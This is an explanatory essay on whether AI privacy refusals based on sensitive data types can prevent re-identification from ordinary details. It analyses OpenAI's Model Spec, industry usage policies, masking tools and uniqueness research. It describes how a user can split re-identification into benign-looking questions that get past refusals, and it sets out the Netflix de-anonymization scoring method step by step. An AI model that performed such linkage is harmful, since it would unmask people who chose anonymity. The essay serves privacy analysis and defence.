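# Can AI refusal rules based on sensitive data types prevent re-identification from harmless details?

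## The question and the terms it needs

Many AI models refuse requests for certain types of personal information, such as home addresses, identity numbers and health records. Re-identification means attaching a real identity to data or text whose author or publisher left it out. It can start from details outside those types, such as a job, a hobby or a commute. Whether these refusals can prevent re-identification is a recent question, but most of the terms for discussing it are older than language models. They come from statistical agencies and privacy regulators, who had to decide when a table or a hospital file was safe to publish.

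In an invented example, a nurse writes an anonymous blog about the hospital where they work. Over two years, the posts mention that the nurse takes a ferry to work, plays the viola in an amateur orchestra, and used to be a pastry cook. A reader asks an AI model for the blogger's home address, and the model refuses. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training the company's models to refuse requests for a private person's home address, even when it is on the internet. The reader then asks which hospital on that coast has staff who commute by ferry, and there is only one. The reader asks which amateur orchestras rehearse nearby, and there are two. When the reader asks who played viola in their spring concerts, the online programmes give seven names. Finally, the reader asks whether the local paper ever wrote about a pastry cook who became a nurse. It did, and the cook in the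 article is one of the seven. Four everyday questions have given the reader the blogger's name without the address.

### The terms

A *direct identifier* is a piece of data that names or points to one person by itself, such as the nurse's full name or passport number. A *quasi-identifier*, such as playing the viola, is a detail that many people share but that helps single out one of them when combined with other details. For an experiment in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers took online profiles whose owners they knew and had a language model remove the owner's direct identifiers, such as personal web addresses and social media handles. They left in institutions, demographics, interests and the names of people connected to the owner because they considered these "too broad to identify the profile owner alone".

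Whether a detail identifies someone depends on the setting. In *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023) define a direct identifier as an attribute that alone enables unique identification "within a specific operational context", which includes any information that third parties and attackers may hold. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, explains that a surname may identify someone in an office but not in the general population, and that a year of birth may single out one member of a family but nobody in a school class. The ICO adds that a person can be identifiable to someone who does not know their name.

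*Auxiliary information* is what the person doing the linking already knows or can look up. For the blog's reader, it includes the concert programmes. *Linkage* is joining records or texts from different sources because they seem to concern the same person, as when the reader matches a viola player in a programme to a cook in a newspaper. The match is a guess and can be wrong. The *anonymity set* is everyone who still fits what is known so far; the programmes cut it to seven people and the newspaper to one. Garfinkel and colleagues give a medical example in which a hospital removes names and patient numbers from a file of test results but leaves in the room and time of each visit. Anyone with a second file of rooms, times and names can put the names back. The hospital cannot know whether such a file exists, so their guide avoids the word "anonymisation".

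The two remaining terms are easy to confuse. *Re-identification* is the reader's conclusion that this particular viola player writes the blog. *Attribute inference* is working out an undisclosed fact about a person from other facts. For example, if the posts mention glucose tablets in a coat pocket and counting carbohydrates at lunch, the writer probably has diabetes. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) drew attention to attribute inference by language models, using ordinary forum and social media posts.

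Re-identification and inference can each happen without the other. The reader might be sure the nurse has diabetes without knowing who the nurse is, or might know who the nurse is without learning anything about their health. Usage varies. The ICO describes inference about someone who is already identifiable, such as guessing a homeowner's income from the published price of the house, while the NIST glossary allows for learning a confidential fact about a person without identifying them. Each can also make the other easier. Guessing the writer's region or age shrinks the anonymity set, and attaching a name to the blog links every confession in it to that person. Garfinkel and colleagues report that careful definitions give the two the same mathematical form.

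The difference matters a lot for refusal rules, though. Health is on almost any list of sensitive data types, so a rule can apply when a model is about to state that someone has diabetes. A viola player's name in a concert programme is not a sensitive type of data. The nurse wants to keep secret the connection between the name and the blog, which are both public.

### Who does the joining

Somebody has to collect the details and somebody has to join them, and what a refusal can achieve depends on who that is.

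In the nurse's case, the model supplied harmless details and a person joined them. The model never stated the harmful conclusion, so it could only have refused to give single details. That would have helped only where the reader could not find the same detail with a search engine. A model might notice the purpose of the four questions if they all came in one conversation, but spread over a week or over several companies' models, they would look like idle curiosity about ferries and music.

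Now suppose that the reader already has the blog, the programmes and the newspaper article, pastes them all in and asks which of the seven is the blogger. Here the person supplies the details and the model joins them. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, call the result "inference-driven linkage" and write the task as a function. In slightly simplified notation it is

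Π(D, A) = (i, E)

where D is the anonymised material, A the auxiliary information, i the identity that the model proposes, and E the evidence from D and A that supports the proposal. In one of their set-ups a model receives a few of someone's film ratings, with errors added, together with 1,000 anonymous rating histories, and has to say which history belongs to the same person. A refusal has its best chance in this situation, because the whole job sits in one request and the model can decline to output i. Refusing to repeat the details would protect nobody, since the person brought them along.

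An *agent*, meaning a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search, can do both jobs. The reader gives it only the blog posts. A starts out empty, and the agent fills it by forming a rough profile of the writer, searching, and checking candidates against what it finds. Wen and Li (2026) study this version in *AgentDoxx*, where the agent has to trace anonymised interview transcripts to named individuals.

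An agent can now refuse, or fail to refuse when it should, at several points: when it receives the task, at each search, at each page it opens, and at the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, observe that when models only answered questions, a developer could enforce privacy in one place by filtering the answer. Agents remove that single checkpoint, they argue, because information passes through queries, retrieved results and stored notes long before any answer exists. An agent might find the nurse's name, decline to print it, and still give a summary with the hospital, the orchestra and a link to the newspaper article. Wen and Li therefore want tests of any defence to cover what the agent "retrieves and assembles, not only what it states".

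*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) uses a related but slightly different taxonomy. It distinguishes the model as "inference engine", which deduces facts about people from material it is given, from the model as "search engine", which gathers scattered public facts about someone. Its example of the latter is a query that finds the name of a person's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions. That query starts with a known person, while re-identification uses details to work out who someone is.

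### Three kinds of protection

A *category rule* refuses or masks information if its type is on a list of sensitive types. It blocks the request for the nurse's address but allows the request for the viola section. Its great advantage is being easy to state and check, since anyone can see whether a string of text is an address.

A *purpose rule* refuses a task because of its aim. It would cover "Who writes this blog?" even though the answer is only a name from a concert programme. Databases have long had versions of both purpose rules and rules based on data type. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attribute-based access control, which decides access by attributes of the requester and the data, and purpose-based access control, which checks each access against the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. The parallel is imperfect because a hospital clerk works under purposes that the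 hospital has written down, while a chatbot user can declare any purpose or none. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, points out that a user can break re-identification into tasks that each look benign.

Re-identification may also occur without any deceit by the user. Ko and colleagues vary the wording of the task in their benchmark, so that some requests are openly for re-identification and others are for an ordinary analysis of the same linkable material. If a model names someone during the ordinary analysis, a rule based only on the user's aim would not prevent it, because the user was not trying to identify anyone.

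*Inference-based protection* judges a disclosure by what someone could learn from it together with everything else available. The list of viola players, for example, is harmless to give a concertgoer but harmful to give a reader who already knows about the blog and the ferry. This approach fits the problem much better, but it requires knowing what else the person asking knows or can find, which nobody fully does. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for published statistics, avoids this problem by using random noise to ensure that results barely depend on whether any one person's record was in the data. Garfinkel and colleagues note that it doesn't require sorting data into direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers and other categories. However, the noise reduces accuracy, and it can't be added in the same way to a chatbot's answer about an orchestra, which isn't a statistic.

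### The argument

The case against relying on category rules has four premises.

1. Details that are on no list of sensitive types can jointly identify a person, or reveal a fact that is on the list.
2. A category rule judges details by their type, one answer at a time, and so lets these details through.
3. AI models make it cheap to collect such details and to join them.
4. Nobody can lengthen the list enough to catch them without making the model refuse most ordinary information about people.

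Therefore category rules alone cannot stop re-identification.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible. OpenAI grants much of it in the same passage that reports the refusal of home addresses, warning that pieces of information that reveal little individually may together give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. Anyone deciding on a policy also needs to know how often this happens, and to whom.

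Premise 2 is about *composition*, in which several disclosures that are each acceptable alone reveal more together. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) offers a legal definition of the resulting harm. Each step is lawful in itself and necessary to the outcome, but the chain as a whole carries information out of the setting where someone shared it, against the norms of that setting and with a real effect on the person. The paper contrasts this with cumulative risk, as when a company runs two badly secured systems and an inspector could find the fault in either. In a compositional case, an inspector who examines any one step correctly finds nothing wrong with it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes the same pattern among cooperating AI agents, whose separate responses are each "locally safe" but together reveal a sensitive attribute.

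Requiring every step to be necessary is stricter than premise 2 needs. Without the viola, the ferry and the pastry shop might still identify the nurse. This redundancy makes re-identification harder for the rule to prevent, because withholding one detail, even a well-chosen one, may not be enough. Premise 2 also combines two claims that a developer could separate. A rule could consider the whole conversation instead of one answer and still judge by type, in which case it would allow the list of viola players as before.

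The conclusion follows without premise 3. A patient person with access to a library could have found the nurse thirty years ago, and no list of sensitive types would have prevented it. Premise 3 gives a reason to care. Ko and colleagues argue that removing names once protected people mainly because linkage took expertise, custom-made algorithms and hours of checking by hand. If models don't reduce that work, the gap in a category rule is old and modest.

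The argument depends mostly on premise 4, since the natural reply to the first two premises is to put more types on the list. Garfinkel and colleagues write that "all information is potentially identifying information". If they are right, a complete list contains everything, and a model that obeyed it could not say who conducts an orchestra or who coached a team. A defender of lists can fairly answer that they were never meant to be complete, and that adding a few especially revealing types, such as exact dates of birth, would remove much of the danger with little downside. Only measurement can show how well this would work. Another answer is to list dangerous combinations instead of types. But to know which combinations are dangerous, someone must estimate how many people fit each one given what other information is available, and a rule built on such estimates is already a form of inference-based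 protection.

The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. Category rules that cannot stop re-identification alone may still be useful as part of a larger defence. Re-identification is a problem for people whose names are unknown to whoever is looking for them. A former partner who already knows the nurse's name doesn't need details about ferries and concert programmes to work it out. That person wants the nurse's new address, and none of the four premises counts against refusing to give it.

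## What the privacy rules of AI models refuse

OpenAI's privacy rule is the easiest to examine because the company publishes it with worked examples. The rule is part of the *Model Spec*, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the section "Protect people's privacy" the highest of five levels of authority. Businesses that build on the models and people who chat with them can change many of the Spec's other instructions, but not this one.

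### One type of data, several answers

Under this section of OpenAI's rules, models must not answer requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if the information is somewhere online. The rule doesn't rest on categories of data alone, because OpenAI says that whether information is private or sensitive "depends in part on context". Models should be able to give information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The section doesn't list data types, so readers have to infer from the examples what models should refuse.

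In one of OpenAI's examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. When the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline. If a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, the model should list them with their contact details. In the longest example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership to a company named Acme asks for a list of everyone who works there, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card information. The model should withhold the home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and card details, and suggest another way to approach the company.

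The rule for phone numbers depends on the role in which someone uses the number, not only on the data type. Estate agents advertise their numbers to get calls, so the rule treats those numbers differently from those of Acme employees, who don't advertise theirs. For Social Security and card numbers, the examples show no context that would make disclosure acceptable. The user's purpose counts for little, and even a legitimate one, such as a business partnership, does not make it acceptable to disclose the employees' phone numbers.

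OpenAI also gives two examples of bad answers to the Acme request. One is a flat refusal. In the other, the model lays out its plan to collect from LinkedIn the names of people who say they work at Acme, generate likely email addresses for them, send test messages to see which ones bounce, and look up their homes on Chicago's property map. OpenAI clearly condemns this linkage, much of which uses public sources, but the plan ends in home addresses, Social Security numbers and card details. The example therefore leaves open whether linking the data is wrong in itself or only because of what it reveals, and a model that learned only to avoid those outputs could still match a viola player to a blog.

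In all these examples, the user starts from a known person or group, unlike in re-identification. A sensible reader would probably count an anonymous blogger's name as "private or sensitive information", since the blogger has deliberately withheld it. The clause about context allows a model to do the same, but none of the examples requires it. The clause also helps only when the model has the context, which a question about viola players does not provide.

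The Spec's section on illicit behaviour comes closer to a purpose rule. If a user indicates illicit intent, models should refuse even information they would otherwise give. In OpenAI's example, a model should not calculate the volume of a sphere for a user who wants to build a spherical bomb, although the formula is in any school textbook. By the same reasoning, a model should not help a reader who announces a plan to find and threaten the nurse, even with a question about ferries.

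Few people with such a plan would announce it, though. When intent is unclear, OpenAI wants models to assume good intentions and usually comply, and never to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intent. Such questions would mostly annoy honest users, since dishonest ones can lie. Identifying an anonymous blogger also may not count as "illicit" when the user has no further plan, because in many places it breaks no law.

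### Material that the user supplies

OpenAI makes an exception for material that users supply. Models should comply with limited requests to translate, summarise, classify or reformat it, even if they would normally withhold such content. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet with each person's name, class year and phone number, which the model should produce. The February 2025 Spec already included this exception. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz lists "sensitive personal data" among the content that it allowed models to transform.

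The exception covers only material from the user's own input. The model should not infer missing parts of disallowed content or fetch such content from a link or a title. OpenAI's reasoning is that someone who already has the content gains little from having it transformed, and many simpler tools could do that anyway. OpenAI also tells models to assume that users have the right to share what they upload.

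This reasoning works for the directory. A spreadsheet is easier than a PDF to match against other files, but anyone could type one up in an hour. The reasoning works badly when a reader pastes in the nurse's blog, the concert programmes and the newspaper article, and asks which of seven people is the blogger. That reader lacks only the connection between the documents, which the model could supply.

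The wording of the exception is harder to apply to this case than its justification. Classification is a permitted task, and the answer would be a name that the user pasted in. But a model could also treat the blogger's name as a missing part that it must not infer, although OpenAI seems to have had things like incomplete weapons instructions in mind. This question may never come up, because the exception matters only for content that a model would otherwise withhold, and a blog, a programme and a newspaper article need not contain any. A model may treat comparing them as ordinary reading. The alumni example is therefore a smaller loophole than it first seems. The larger difficulty is still whether a model treats the connection itself as private.

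### What changed in 2026

The entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* on the Spec revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to the privacy rule. The revision of October 29, 2026 reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not address. The release note for the October revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, announces new guidance on context, memory and personalisation but mentions no change to how models handle requests for information about other people.

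Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing models from "exposing private personal information" as a purpose of its highest-level rules. Most other rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction that models should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This could stop an agent from passing a forbidden search to another agent, but it has no effect on searches that no rule restricts.

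The revision also contains a rule that explicitly depends on context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI now asks for "contextual integrity", meaning that information that is fine in a private reply may be out of place in an email or a shared document. For example, if a user has told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. A list of sensitive types would handle this case badly, because pregnancy is health information whoever the audience is, yet the model can discuss it with the user herself.

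This principle would suit the nurse's case well, since their name is fine in a concert programme but out of place beside the blog. But the example shows the model keeping a user's secrets from others, rather than protecting a stranger from the user. It is also an easy case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult ones. A draft that declines the wine tasting and asks for several months' leave from May, without mentioning a baby, would be a more instructive example.

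As with earlier versions, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### What other companies prohibit

The Spec describes a model's behaviour. Companies also publish usage policies, which govern what customers may do with their products, and these can be compared across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The table paraphrases each policy's privacy rules and gives the date of the version.

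| Policy | Data it names | Acts it prohibits | What makes them acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies (October 2025) | Private or sensitive information | Aggregating, monitoring, profiling, distributing | The person's authorisation |
| Anthropic, usage policy (September 2025) | Non-public contact details, health data, biometric and neural data | Collecting, soliciting or gaining access to the data; tracking people | Permission or consent |
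| Google, generative AI prohibited use policy (December 2024) | Personal data and biometrics | Using the data; tracking or monitoring people | Consent |
| Meta, acceptable use policy for Llama 4 (2025) | Private or sensitive information, including identity, health and demographics | Collecting, processing, disclosing, generating, inferring | A legal right to do so |

These rules restrict acts on certain types of data, rather than types of data alone, and in every row the same act on the same data can be acceptable if the person has agreed or the law permits it. Two entries come close to the nurse's problem. OpenAI's ban on aggregating would cover someone who gathers scattered details into a profile, and Meta's ban on inferring information about identity almost describes re-identification.

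A model can hardly apply such a policy during a conversation, because it cannot check whether anyone has given consent. Companies can enforce it in other ways. In the Spec, OpenAI mentions blocking particular requests, monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports, and explains that the model often lacks the context to judge misuse. Enforcement is weaker still for Llama, because anyone can download the model and run it privately, where Meta cannot monitor the conversations.

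Anthropic addresses its models directly in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The constitution lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh against each other. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A model that weighs privacy as a value could object to unmasking a blogger even if no list of sensitive data included bloggers' names. But nobody can work out from the document how Claude would answer the question about the viola section.

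The AILuminate benchmark, which the industry consortium MLCommons first released in December 2024, grades models' responses to prompts in twelve hazard categories. The privacy category covers responses that contain sensitive, non-public personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. This definition depends on the type of data, its availability and its likely effect. It is narrower than OpenAI's rule in one respect, since OpenAI wants models to withhold some information that is already online. The reference to physical security could in principle cover the name of a blogger with enemies. But the first version grades responses to single prompts, and none of the answers about ferries, orchestras and viola players contains anything non-public, so a model could give all of them and still get a perfect score.

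### Software that masks listed types

Refusals apply to requests, but organisations can also run masking software over the text of documents, logs or training data before a model processes them. Microsoft's Presidio, an open-source tool, does this in two stages. First, an analyser searches the text for types of information such as names, places, phone numbers and bank details, and users can add their own types. It finds rigidly formatted data with patterns and arithmetic checks, such as the checksum that a credit card number must satisfy. It finds names and places with a language-processing model. Nearby words such as "phone" can raise the analyser's confidence in a match. A second component then replaces, blanks out or encrypts whatever the analyser found.

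OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small language model adapted for the same job. It recognises eight types of data: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The model reads the whole text in one pass and scores every *token*, a word or piece of a word, for each possible label. A label gives the type of data and whether the token begins, continues or ends an item, or is the whole item. This gives 32 labels, plus one for tokens that belong to no item. The software then picks the best-scoring sequence of labels that is valid as a whole. For example, a token cannot be labelled as continuing a phone number unless an earlier token begins that number.

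The filter also uses the surrounding words to distinguish a private individual's details from public information, but it only checks whether something belongs to one of the eight types. OpenAI demonstrates the filter on an email from a Maya Chen to a colleague. The filter masks both names, the email address, the phone number, a project file number and a product's launch date. It leaves in the subject line about second-quarter planning and the remark that the two met earlier that day, which would probably let anyone in the office guess who wrote the email.

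The filter would also leave in the details about the nurse's ferry, viola and pastry, because occupation, hobby and commute are not among the eight types it detects. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool". On a standard test, it finds about 98% of the items it should, but the test counts only items of those eight types.

### The case for lists

Developers have good reasons to rely on types of data despite these gaps. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that explicit rules make behaviour more predictable and help people tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or a deliberate choice. A model has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation, intent or later use of an answer. OpenAI's argument applies to explicit rules in general, but it suits rules about data types particularly well because a model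 can recognise a card number without information about the person who wants it.

For the same reason, users cannot easily get around a type-based rule by inventing a justification. If someone asks for the Acme employees' Social Security numbers and falsely claims to need them for a business partnership, a charity or a police investigation, the model still refuses.

Rules based on data types are also easier to test. An evaluator can write a thousand requests for home addresses and count the addresses in the replies. The evaluator can also count wrongful refusals, such as withholding the mayor's office number. Testing whether a model refuses requests that would help identify someone is harder, because the evaluator first has to establish what else the user could know. Detecting data types also takes less computation. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a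 model, but uses only 50 million at a time, and it can run on the user's own machine so that unmasked text never leaves it. Asking a large model to consider everything a document might reveal would take far more computation and could mean sending the document elsewhere.

The strongest reason for these rules is probably that a single item can do harm. A thief can spend someone's money with a card number and a few other details, and a stalker who has a home address can be at the door that evening. The hospital's name and the viola do harm only after someone combines them with other information, and most people who ask about them mean no harm. A developer who could have only one privacy rule might reasonably choose to withhold addresses and account numbers.

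These advantages shrink as a rule becomes more sensitive to context. A model has to use judgement to decide whether a phone number belongs to an estate agent's business or private life, and different models may decide differently. OpenAI accepts some need for judgement. It uses examples and lists of considerations for grey areas, and does not expect explicit rules ever to capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

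### How mixed the rules are

Masking software comes closest to a pure category rule of the protections described here. OpenAI's privacy section includes some data that models should withhold in every example, while other cases depend on the person's role. Usage policies depend mainly on acts and consent. These differences exist largely because companies and models can see different things. A company can look at an account's behaviour over months and may learn of a complaint, so it can enforce a ban on profiling. A model answering one question mostly has only the text in front of it, where types of data are easy to recognise.

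OpenAI's Spec is therefore more than a list. A model that applied its clause about context could refuse to name the nurse without violating the Spec. The objection to category rules does apply to the concrete parts of what OpenAI and others have written, such as the worked examples and the masking labels, which deal with phone numbers, addresses and account numbers. Whether models apply the same caution to a name in a concert programme depends on how well their training generalises, which the wording of a policy cannot determine.

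## How ordinary details identify a person

Suppose someone posts anonymously on a health forum about living with lupus, and mentions living in a certain town of 20,000 people, working as a veterinary nurse and having twins. If 1 in 1,000 residents is a veterinary nurse and 1 in 40 has twins, the town has about 20 veterinary nurses, and the expected number who also have twins is 0.5.

The writer certainly fits the description, so what matters is whether anyone else does. Each of the other 19,999 residents fits with a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/40, or 1 in 40,000. The chance that none of them fits is

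(1 − 1/40,000)^19,999 ≈ e^−0.5 ≈ 61%

If the writer also mentions keeping bees, and 1 in 100 people keep bees, the expected number of other people who fit drops from 0.5 to 0.005. The chance that the writer is the only person who fits rises to e^−0.005, or about 99.5%.

Even without the bees, a searcher who could see everyone in town who fits would name the right person about 79% of the time. This is higher than 61% because the searcher can guess when more than one person fits, and a guess between two people is right half the time.

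Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, so that veterinary nurses are as likely as anyone else to have twins. But if most veterinary nurses are of an age to have children, perhaps 1 in 20 of them has twins. About one other nurse would then fit, and the chance that the writer is the only match would fall to 37%. Dependence can also make the writer easier to identify. Veterinary nurses aged 75 are much rarer than you would expect from the separate figures for job and age.

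The same calculation is easier to extend in *bits*, where one bit is the information needed to halve the number of candidates. Singling out one of the town's 20,000 residents takes log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3 bits. The job supplies 10.0 bits and the twins 5.3, for a total of 15.3. That is one bit more than necessary, so the expected number of other people who fit is 2^−1, or 0.5. The bees add another 6.6 bits. A large crowd gives little protection, because finding someone among 20 million people instead of 20,000 takes only about 10 more bits, roughly what the writer revealed by mentioning the job.

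As with the blogging nurse, a searcher could identify the writer by asking an AI model everyday questions, here about the town's veterinary practices and their staff. The searcher already knows that the writer has lupus, and the name links that diagnosis to a particular person. A rule against disclosing diagnoses never applies, because the searcher never asks for one.

### Birth dates and postcodes

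The shares in this example are made up, but real ones can be estimated from census data. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used summaries of the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of Americans were probably unique in their combination of five-digit ZIP code (a postal area), sex and date of birth. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

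The summaries gave age groups but not birth dates, so Sweeney used a threshold. People aged 19 to 24 can have 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations of birth date and sex. If a ZIP code had at most 4,380 residents of that age, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if it had more, none of them. One ZIP code with a state university in New York had 4,666, so Sweeney counted none of them. The rule overcounts unique people just below the threshold. If 4,380 people were randomly assigned one of 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them would have a combination that no one else had.

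Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's estimate using the 2000 census, which gives the number of males and females of each age in each area. Golle assumed that births fall evenly across the year and calculated how many people would share their birthday with nobody of the same age and sex in their ZIP code. The calculation is the same as in the veterinary nurse example, with 1/365 in place of 1/40,000. The result was 63% of the population, or 61% with the 1990 data. Golle was not certain why this was lower than Sweeney's 87%, but suspected the way the 1990 census tabulated ages by ZIP code. Sweeney's threshold probably contributed too. Golle's lower figure is safer to use and still covers most of the population.

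Counting in bits gives a similar result. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts ZIP code, sex and birth date together at 29.7 bits of information, while singling out one American takes between 28 and 29. As with the veterinary nurse, the extra bit or so makes most people unique, but a sizeable minority still share their details with someone else.

These estimates still treat birthdays as independent of everything else. Independence is a reasonable assumption for birthdays but not for most details. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) dropped it in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. Their statistical model learns from a sample how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. From this it estimates p, the share of people with a given combination of values. The chance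 that someone with that combination is unique among n people is (1 − p)^(n−1), the formula used for the veterinary nurse.

The researchers tested the model on 210 populations for which they had the full data, so they could check its answers. When they trained it on 1% of each US population, about 5% of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not. They also used the model to estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. Someone who blogs for two years may well mention that many attributes, though hardly anyone lists them all in a single post.

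### Films, journeys and purchases

Most people would guess that a birth date and a postcode help to identify them, but film ratings seem less revealing. In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million ratings from 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. Its privacy policy described film ratings as "non-personal information".

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

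1. The searcher writes down a few films that the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates.
2. For each record in the dataset, the program compares the ratings and dates of those films with the searcher's notes. In slightly tidied notation, each film earns e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30) points, where r is the difference in stars and d the difference in days.
3. It multiplies each film's points by 1/log(s), where s is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
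4. It adds up the points to give the record a score.
5. It subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the result by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the answer is above 1.5, the program names the top record as the match. Otherwise it reports that there is no match.

The last step matters because Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target might not be among them. To check for false matches, the researchers deleted a target's record and ran the program again. It usually reported, correctly, that there was no match.

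Eight film ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Even without dates, a searcher who had six of eight films right, all from outside the 500 most-rated, could single out 84% of subscribers. Ninety percent of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

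A short proof in the paper helps explain why so few details suffice. If each randomly chosen detail about the target rules out at least half of the wrong records, then at most N/2^m wrong records remain out of N after m details. With 480,189 records and 25 details, that limit is about 0.014 of a record. The proof covers difficult cases, and far fewer details were enough in the real data because people's tastes differ so much. For most subscribers, nobody else in the dataset had a closely similar list of films.

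Narayanan and Shmatikov then applied the method to public ratings by a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. They found two strong matches among the Netflix records, scoring 28 and 15 standard deviations above their respective runners-up, but could not confirm either one. From one of the two Netflix records, they could make guesses about the person's politics and religion that the public ratings alone did not support. Few lists of sensitive data include film ratings, though many include politics and religion.

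Places and times are at least as revealing. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* cites this result as a forerunner of its own work on text. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* measured uniqueness in groups of up to a million people and found that it fell ever more slowly as the groups grew. The paper extended the trend to 20 million people as a straight line, which should overstate the decline, and estimated that at least 73% of people would still be unique on four points and at least 90% on five.

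An ordinary commute provides two of those points. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, Zang and colleagues found that a searcher with users' home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from the two phone towers each person used most, probably those near home and work. De Montjoye and other colleagues extended the phone research to credit card records, using a handful of purchases instead of places.

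### Uniqueness and identification

Most of these figures measure how many people are unique, not how many a searcher could name. A unique record stays anonymous until someone finds the same details next to a name. A source that links those details to names may not exist, or it may omit people or contain mistakes. Statisticians who work on data release have raised this objection for years, and their main example is the best-known re-identification case.

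In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without their names. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked for the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's ZIP code. The hospital data contained a record with the same three details.

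Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, points out that the voter list covered only about 55% of the city's residents. The medical record could therefore have belonged to an unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code. An estimated 150 to 175 men of Weld's age lived in the ZIP code, and Barth-Jones calculates a 62–66% chance that none of the others shared Weld's birthday. The paper concludes that the voter list could not establish the match.

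This calculation seems to understate the chance that the match was correct, because it includes men whom the voter list had already ruled out. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of voting-age residents were missing from the list. If the same was true of men of Weld's age, about 60 remained who could have shared his birthday, and the chance that none did was nearly 85%. Rocher and colleagues used a model without the voter list and estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that the match was correct. By either estimate, the three demographic details made the match likely but not certain. If the hospital file had also given the number of children each patient had (Weld had five), the model's estimate for a correct match would have been 99.8%.

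According to Barth-Jones, news coverage settled which record was Weld's. He had collapsed at a public ceremony, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could look for a record with that admission date and those tests. This is a fair correction to the famous story, but it doesn't show that category rules would work. It replaces one set of ordinary details with another, which newspapers had already published.

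El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) make a broader version of the objection in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They searched more than 1,500 articles for attacks that had actually re-identified people, rather than estimates of the risk, and found 14. These attacks re-identified 26% of records on average, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 48%. The publisher had prepared the data according to an accepted standard in only two cases. One of those involved health records, and the attack correctly identified 2 of about 15,000 people.

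The 26% is hard to interpret because it could be too high or too low. It counts the Weld case as one success in 135,000 records, although Sweeney was looking for only one person. It also leaves out unpublished attacks, whether they failed or the attacker had reasons to keep quiet. The result for properly prepared health data is more informative, though it comes from a single study. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in a later correction that El Emam founded Privacy Analytics and that all the authors do consulting work on de-identification. Their recommendations should therefore be treated with care, but it is easy to check that verified attacks are scarce.

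El Emam and colleagues also explain that a match needs checking because several people may fit, someone may have mistyped a date, or the source containing the names may be older than the data. In the veterinary nurse's town, someone who searches for the writer and picks the wrong person will wrongly conclude that this person has lupus.

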